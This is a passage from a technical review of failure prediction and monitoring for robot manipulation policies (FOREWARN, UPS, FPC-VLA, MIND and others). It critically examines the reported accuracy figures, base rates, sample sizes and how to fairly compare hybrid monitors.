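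Wu and colleagues therefore also tested FOREWARN as a monitor that accepts or rejects a single plan before the robot executes it. They used 20 rollouts each for the cup and the bag. The published rates imply these totals:

| Monitor and instruction | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| FOREWARN, original | 20 of 23 | 4 of 17 |
| Classifier, original | 21 of 23 | 4 of 17 |
| FOREWARN, new | 17 of 22 | 5 of 18 |
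| Classifier, new | 7 of 22 | 16 of 18 |

FOREWARN's balanced accuracy is 0.82 with the original instructions and 0.75 with the new ones. That is respectable for a prediction made before the robot moves, though both figures come from 40 rollouts of two short tasks.

The team attributes the remaining errors mainly to the world model, whose predictions were correct in 78% of cases. But the descriptions were hardly more accurate, at 80%, while the final judgment was correct in 93% of cases with the original instructions. The complete monitor's plain accuracy of 83% is higher than the world model's because a wrong prediction can still lead to the right verdict. For example, if the world model predicts that the gripper will touch the water but the gripper actually knocks the cup over, the monitor is still correct to reject the plan.

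Wu, Si and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* that vision alone is often insufficient when success depends on contact forces, so they use touch as well as vision to verify candidate actions.

### When to act, ask or learn

FOREWARN picks one of its candidates even if none is suitable or the instruction is ambiguous. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses both problems with a system called uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS). UPS samples ten plans, predicts their outcomes with a world model and uses a Gemini model to describe the predicted images. A second Gemini model then assigns a probability to each distinct outcome and to the option "none of the above".

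A VLM's stated confidence can be badly off. Suppose a user wants a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten plans put it in the right-hand hole. Asked directly, the VLM strongly favours that option and overlooks the possibility that the user is left-handed. UPS instead prompts the VLM to list the possible meanings θ of the instruction, with a probability for each, and then to rate every option y under each meaning. The final probability is

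P(y) = Σ P(y | θ) P(θ), summed over the meanings θ.

If the VLM gives an 80% probability that the user is right-handed, the right-hand hole gets about 0.8 and "none of the above" gets about 0.2.

Conformal prediction then sets a cutoff for these probabilities. The team collected 80 instructions, half of them ambiguous, and marked every acceptable option at each stage of the task. The score for an instruction is 1 minus the lowest probability that the VLM gave to any acceptable option at any stage. For a target of 85%, the threshold q is the 69th smallest of the 80 scores. In use, UPS keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q, and the robot acts on what remains:

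- If a single plan remains, the robot executes it.
- If several options remain, the robot asks the user which one they meant, and the VLM judges the plans again with the clarified instruction.
- If only "none of the above" remains, a person steers the arm. These corrections train a small network that adjusts the policy's actions.

For example, if q = 0.65, the cutoff is 0.35. If the user just says to put a cup in a bin, and the left and right bins get 0.50 and 0.45, the robot asks which bin to use. If the user specifies the left bin but every plan puts the cup in the right bin, "none of the above" might get 0.90, and the robot asks for help.

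All acceptable options are guaranteed to remain in at least 85% of cases, averaged over clear and ambiguous instructions. When an instruction has two acceptable options, they share the probability, so it always scores at least 0.5. Most of the misses are therefore likely to involve ambiguous instructions. The guarantee also assumes that the world model's predictions and the descriptions are correct, but FOREWARN's results show that they often are not.

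On a real arm, the team tested 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions for putting a cup in one of two bins. In trials that neither succeeded nor failed, the robot asked for help:

| Method | Clear, succeeded | Clear, failed | Ambiguous, succeeded | Ambiguous, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 65% | 35% | 65% |
| FOREWARN, uncalibrated | 80% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| UPS with questions | 85% | 5% | 65% | 10% |
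| UPS with questions and retraining | 90% | 10% | 80% | 20% |

Asking questions reduced failures on ambiguous instructions from eight to two in 20 trials. It raised success by 15 percentage points; the advertised 30% improvement also includes the effect of retraining. The robot asked for help in five of the 20 ambiguous trials before retraining and in none afterwards. Successes rose by three, but failures also rose by two.

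The test instructions came from the same list as the calibration instructions, so these results don't show how well the calibration handles unfamiliar wording. In a simulated task that used new wording, placing a nut on a peg, asking questions raised success from 0% to 55% on ambiguous instructions but lowered it from 65% to 60% on clear ones. The uncalibrated VLM had rejected every plan in 17 of the 20 ambiguous trials, usually when a suitable one was available. It was too cautious in this task, whereas Yuan and colleagues emphasize overconfidence.

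UPS also needed less human help. In the cup task, people intervened in 6% of steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of the policy disagreed. This measure counts a question as one step, however long the user takes to answer.

### FPC-VLA: checking the gripper without a world model

A VLM may not need a world model to predict only a moment ahead. *FPC-VLA* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) adds a supervisor, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model, to a VLA. The supervisor runs only when the VLA is about to open or close the gripper. It receives the current image, the task and a question such as whether the gripper should close in the next step. By then, the gripper is usually close to the object, so the image shows much of what determines the outcome.

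If the supervisor outputs "yes", the robot carries out the action. If it outputs "no", it also outputs a correction, such as a large movement up and a small one to the left, and the system shifts the action accordingly. The check lengthens a call from 0.18 to 1.77 seconds, but it runs at most three times per task.

Most of the supervisor's training examples come from successful demonstrations. A program finds each moment when the gripper opens or closes and keeps that image and the three before it. In the earlier images, the gripper isn't yet in position, and the difference between the actions provides the correction. This gives 100,000 examples per robot without anyone recording a failure. But these examples mostly show good grasps a moment too early, which may look different from failing ones. The team added 10,000 examples from simulation and from people steering real robots.

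For their ablation, Yang and colleagues averaged task success over two simulated and two real tasks. They repeated part of it with random displacements of the arm:

| Version | Normal conditions | Arm displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Complete FPC-VLA | 82.1% | 66.1% |
| Without the supervisor | 74.4% | 50.8% |
| Supervisor without corrections | 75.4% | – |
| Without action fusion | 38.0% | – |

Under normal conditions, the supervisor added 7.7 percentage points, nearly all of which disappeared without the corrections. At the trial counts the paper gives for its main tests, this is a difference of 12 successes in 148 attempts, which could be chance. The benefit was larger and more convincing when the arm was displaced, at 15.3 points, or 22 successes. Yang and colleagues report that displacement reduced success by 31.3% without the supervisor and 16% with it, but both figures are percentage-point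 drops from the complete system's 82.1%. The version without the supervisor fell 23.6 points from its own normal result of 74.4%.

Action fusion, a weighted average of the VLA's recent predictions for the same moment, made a far larger difference. It doesn't predict failures, so FPC-VLA's lead over other VLAs is poor evidence that the supervisor helps.

The ablation also doesn't measure the supervisor's accuracy, because a false alarm may do no harm if the correction is small, and a correct alarm may not help if the correction points the wrong way. Yang and colleagues tested the supervisor's answers separately and found them more accurate than those of four general VLMs, but they had fine-tuned only the supervisor on this kind of question.

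Producing useful corrections seems to be hard for VLMs in general. *Can VLMs Diagnose and Recover from VLA Manipulation Faults?* (2026) reports that current models still have limited ability to help robots recover reliably, while accurate human-level feedback can substantially improve task success.

Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the supervisor can't handle an object that slips after a successful grasp. If a pot falls on the way to the stove, the supervisor doesn't run a check because the gripper command hasn't changed. FOREWARN could reject the plan in advance, but only if its world model predicted the slip.

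## How far the reported accuracy figures can be trusted

Most accuracy figures for failure predictors come from a few dozen to a few hundred recordings. Failures are common in these recordings, and a failed rollout often continues long after something has gone wrong. In real use, a good policy seldom fails, a person may stop a failing robot within seconds, and every false alarm interrupts useful work. A predictor that scores well on recordings may therefore do less well in real use, even if the tasks and the lighting stay the same. Changed conditions can lower accuracy further, and a VLM's accuracy also varies widely between sources of recordings.

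### Recognising failures that have already happened

MIND, a monitor described in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026), scored far better in simulation than on a real robot. Like SAFE, MIND uses the policy's activations, but it first splits them into simpler parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation vector from a few features in a large dictionary. For OpenVLA, the dictionary has 16,384 features, of which about 50 or fewer are active in a typical vector.

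MIND's explanations of its alarms are much less reliable than the alarms themselves. In simulation, they gave the right type of failure for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. MIND names a feature after a concept, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", if the concept is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active enough. A linear model computes the failure score from how often each named feature has been on recently and how often it has switched on or off, and the explanation lists the concepts that contributed most to the alarm. For example, if "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, the policy is probably about to close the gripper too early.

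The training labels are almost the reverse of VLA-TuG's. Steps from the failure onset onward count as failure, and MIND leaves out the earlier steps of failed rollouts. These are the AUROC values for π0.5, with an ordinary monitor on the full activations for comparison:

| Setting | Failures and successes | Full activations | MIND | Best MIND variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, four LIBERO tasks | 77 and 88 | 0.988 | 0.991 | – |
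| Real robot, pot and lid on a stove | 11 and 8 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Real robot, stacking cups | 14 and 8 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The reported 0.84 has a 95% interval from 0.64 to 1.00. It also somewhat overstates performance, because it is the best result among several variants that Ahmed and colleagues fixed in advance. The interval for the main version on the same task, 0.44 to 0.95, includes chance performance.

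Ahmed and colleagues attribute the gap to how much of each failed recording comes after the onset of failure. In simulation, failed rollouts run to the time limit, and 64 to 66% of the frames in OpenVLA's failed rollouts come after the onset. On the real robot, the operator stopped a failing attempt after about two seconds, so the share was 9 to 14%.

Failures are easy to recognise in a rollout's late frames. If a pot slips at step 100 of a 300-step rollout, the gripper is empty and the pot lies on the table for the next 200 steps. AUROC is computed from each rollout's highest score, so a monitor whose score stays low until step 150 can still rank this failure above every success. The true positive rate has the same weakness. Agia, for example, counts a warning at any step of a failed rollout as correct.

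To check whether the small number of robot attempts could explain the gap, the team also reduced the OpenVLA data to the robot's counts. The median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00, so small numbers are an unlikely explanation. But this doesn't show that the late frames are the cause, because a real robot differs from a simulator in many other ways. A more direct test would end the simulated recordings two seconds after the onset and measure how far the AUROC falls.

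MIND does more than count steps. In simulation, its median alarm came 10 to 28 steps after the onset of failure, compared with 49 to 158 steps for a rule that flags any attempt longer than 95% of the successful ones. On OpenVLA, only 7 to 21% of the alarms from one MIND variant came before the onset. Ahmed and colleagues consider this a strength because the alarms respond to the failure itself. That is a fair argument for a detector, but since so few alarms come before the onset, the high AUROC is not evidence of early warning.

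Other monitors lose most of their apparent accuracy without the late part of the rollout. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* reports 500 simulated rollouts, 51 of them failures, in which the number of policy calls by itself predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.999. When limited to the first five calls, four monitors had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.60. Catching 80% of the failures at that stage would have meant false alarms on 64 to 84% of the successes.

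A score can depend on the length of a recording even when the recording shows the failure. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) evaluates measures for finding defective demonstrations, in which the robot drops a bowl. One measure, the length of the arm's path, had an AUROC of 1.000 on full recordings. Its AUROC was 0.500 when all recordings were cut to 324 steps, even though the gripper had already released the bowl by that step in 91% of the defective demonstrations.

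### Warnings that leave time to act

An alarm raised before a rollout ends may still come too late to save it. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, therefore compared the timing of alarms with a point of no return. They ran OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, restored saved simulator states from failed rollouts, and let the policy continue four times from each state, with some randomness in its actions. They defined the point of no return as the earliest tested state such that every continuation from it, and from every later tested state, failed.

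Their predictor, a logistic regression on sparse features, had an AUROC of 0.81 over all steps. Before the point of no return, it was 0.71, with an interval from 0.62 to 0.79. The threshold determined how many warnings came in time:

| Alarm threshold | Successes with a false alarm | Failures flagged in time | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
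| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

The average of the share of failures flagged in time and the share of successes not flagged is between 0.60 and 0.65, depending on the threshold. This is much lower than the AUROC of 0.81, though it rests on an imprecise estimate of the point of no return. Four continuations give only a rough success probability, and some fail only because time runs out. The estimate also applies only to recovery by the same policy, so a person might still save an attempt that OpenVLA can't.

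### Alarms during ordinary operation

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, found that a failure probe could score very well in retrospect and still raise frequent warnings in use. They ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO-10 tasks and covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which lowered the success rate from 57% to 17%. They then trained a linear probe on the model's activations to recognise the last steps before a failure. Within failed rollouts, the probe separated these steps from the others with an AUROC of 0.972, but it raised 3.32 warnings per episode when the images were unaltered.

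Some of these warnings may have been correct, because OpenVLA fails on 43% of clean episodes. The high count also results largely from the threshold, which Mahato and Ren set so that 5% of all clean steps exceed it. In an episode of 400 steps, that is 20 steps on average, and two in a row are enough to trigger a warning. A threshold based on the highest score in each successful rollout would have produced far fewer warnings but missed more failures.

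The AUROC is also less impressive than it looks. Mahato and Ren trained and tested the probe on separate runs, but with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC was 0.689. At most 16 steps in each failed rollout counted as the run-up to failure, so even a low false positive rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. The area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.352.

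A monitor can also perform worse once the robot responds to it. In the version of the test that gave the 3.32 warnings per clean episode, each warning made the robot pause for a few steps. With the covered image, the probe's AUROC was 0.815 in this version and 0.972 when the robot ignored the probe. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* describes a related problem in a controller that requests new plans more often when the policy's plans for reworded instructions disagree. The threshold should have flagged 10% of calls, but it flagged 15.6% in ordinary rollouts. This rose to 33.3% when the controller was active, because the controller made extra calls in the states that triggered it. Recordings of a policy running without intervention can't reveal this feedback.

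### When failures are rare

Suppose a predictor has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.1. Few predictors do this well on unseen tasks. How far a user can trust its alarms still depends on how often the policy fails. These are the counts for 1,000 rollouts:

| Rollouts that fail | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 450 | 50 | 10% |
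| 100 (10%) | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 (1%) | 9 | 99 | 92% |

In Landeg and Tambe's backtracking experiments, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.977 on 2,772 rollouts of π0.5, of which 135 failed. At the threshold they used, it caught 80% of failures and raised false alarms on 2.0% of successes, which gives 108 correct alarms and about 53 false ones. A lower threshold caught 96% of failures but raised false alarms on 6.1% of successes, which gives about 130 correct alarms and 161 false ones. It thus caught 22 more failures but raised 108 more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a missed failure is at least five times as harmful as a false alarm.

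The reverse figure, the share of rollouts without an alarm that succeed, makes a predictor look better than it is when failures are rare. In the middle row of the table above, 810 of the 820 rollouts without an alarm succeed, or 99%, but so do 90% of all rollouts. In Landeg and Tambe's live tests, the figure was between 99.7% and 99.99%. They point out that this means few failures went unflagged, but it doesn't measure how often the intervention was necessary.

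Researchers make failures common in their tests because they would otherwise have to run thousands of attempts to collect enough. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, moved and rotated objects until π0.5 failed in 30% of simulated attempts. Precision, F1 and any other measure that depends on the failure rate therefore don't carry over from these tests to a policy that rarely fails. Failures provoked in this way may also be easier or harder to detect than natural ones.

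If 5% of rollouts fail and the predictor catches 80% of those failures, it must raise false alarms on fewer than 0.5% of successful rollouts for nine in ten of its alarms to be right. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 640 successful rollouts with no false alarms.

### What twenty rollouts can show

Real-robot tests are much smaller than that. If a monitor judges 18 of 20 rollouts correctly, its measured accuracy is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If its true accuracy were at the lower limit, it would have a 2.5% chance of judging 18 or more correctly. At the upper limit, it would have the same chance of judging 18 or fewer correctly. With 180 correct out of 200, the interval narrows to between 85% and 94%.

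The true positive rate and the false alarm rate are even less certain, because each depends on only part of the test set. MIND's best variant caught 8 of 11 failures on the stove task and raised one false alarm in 8 successes. The intervals are 39 to 94% for the true positive rate and 0.3 to 53% for the false alarm rate.

A large test can still contain too few failures. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, one set of 500 rollouts had only 14 failures, and after controlling for length, the interval for every monitor's AUROC included 0.5, which is chance level. The paper rightly describes this as "an absence of power" and not as evidence that the monitors don't work.

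Counting steps instead of rollouts doesn't solve the problem, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. Rollouts of the same task also resemble one another. The same paper reports that one way of choosing between instructions raised OpenVLA's success rate by 10 points, with an interval from 3 to 17. The interval widened to between −2 and 22 when the calculation also allowed for a different choice of tasks. A claim that a monitor works on unseen tasks needs the wider kind of interval, which few papers report.

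### Different policies, different warning signs

A score measured on one policy may not apply to another, even for a monitor that uses only the actions. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, compared simple warning signs in three policies that generate actions in different ways. VQ-BeT picks from a learned set of discrete action codes, Diffusion Policy refines random noise into a smooth movement, and ACT outputs action chunks directly. Despite the paper's title, none of the three is a VLA built on a pretrained vision-language model. These are the AUROC values for predicting failure:

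| Warning sign | VQ-BeT, PushT | Diffusion Policy, PushT | ACT, two-armed cube transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the movement reverses direction | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Movements above a speed limit | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

The first two columns are the easiest to compare because they cover the same task. Jerk is a strong sign of failure in VQ-BeT but useless in Diffusion Policy, which tends to fail by stalling smoothly. Gupta also attributes ACT's middle value for jerk to the way it generates actions, but the different task and robot used for ACT could equally explain it.

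Reversals indicate failure in all three policies, but Gupta computed every measure over the whole episode. A policy that has already failed may jitter until time runs out, so these values don't show that reversals can warn of a failure before it happens. Gupta ran all the tests in simulation and didn't test OpenVLA or π0. The advice to monitor jerk in OpenVLA is therefore an extrapolation, and a doubtful one, since OpenVLA often fails by freezing.

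Some evidence points to similar differences on real robots. When Seligmann and colleagues tested a block task, the consistency score STAC caught none of X-VLA's failures but 62% of the other policy's. *PhAIL* (2026), a real-robot benchmark, reports that safety stops ended 12.2% of SmolVLA's episodes and none of ACT's, while ACT dropped more objects outside the workspace. A monitor tuned to one of these policies would have to detect a different mix of failures if used on the other.

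### A fair test of a hybrid against its parts

These problems affect any single monitor. Comparing a hybrid with its parts adds another problem, because the hybrid usually differs from each part in several ways at once. A fair comparison would hold four things fixed.

The learned predictor, the VLM and the hybrid should all be tested on the same recorded rollouts, from tasks not used to tune any of them. Separate rollouts add noise even when they start from the same states. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, two runs of one policy from the same 500 starting states ended differently in 4% of cases. If the robot responds to alarms, each method needs its own rollouts, with several runs from each starting state.

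A hybrid that raises more alarms will usually catch more failures, but so will a single predictor with a lower threshold, so the two should be compared at the same false alarm rate. The predictor tested by Rogers and colleagues flagged 33% of failures in time with false alarms on 14% of successes, and 55% with false alarms on 25%. A hybrid could show the same 22-point gain even if its second part contributed nothing. The rate also depends on how scores are combined: Römer and colleagues found far fewer false alarms when an alarm required both of FIPER's scores than when either was enough. A VLM that answers in one word has no threshold to adjust, but testers can measure the hybrid's false alarm rate and then set the learned predictor's threshold to match it.

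The test should count only alarms that arrive before a deadline, such as the onset of failure or the point of no return, and should include the VLM's reply time when measuring when an alarm arrives. Otherwise, a hybrid can gain accuracy by waiting until the failure is obvious.

A hybrid also uses more computation than the learned predictor alone, and the extra computation might help even without a VLM. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* shows how to separate the effect of extra computation from the effect of how it is used. Running OpenVLA on four wordings of an instruction and executing the most central action lowered its success rate by 16.8 points. Combining four random samples from the original wording in the same way left the rate almost unchanged, so the harm came from the rewording, not from combining four actions. For a hybrid, the equivalent control replaces the VLM with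 a second learned predictor that uses a similar amount of computation. If this version does equally well, the gain doesn't depend on information specific to the VLM.

Using the same recordings also makes the comparison more statistically efficient, because only the rollouts on which two monitors disagree can show which one is better. But small gains still take a lot of data to confirm. Suppose only the hybrid catches 10% of all failures, and only the learned predictor catches another 5%. The test needs about 470 failed rollouts to have an 80% chance of detecting this five-point gain at the usual significance level. If the policy fails 5% of the time, that means more than 9,000 attempts, which is practical in a simulator but hardly on a single robot arm.
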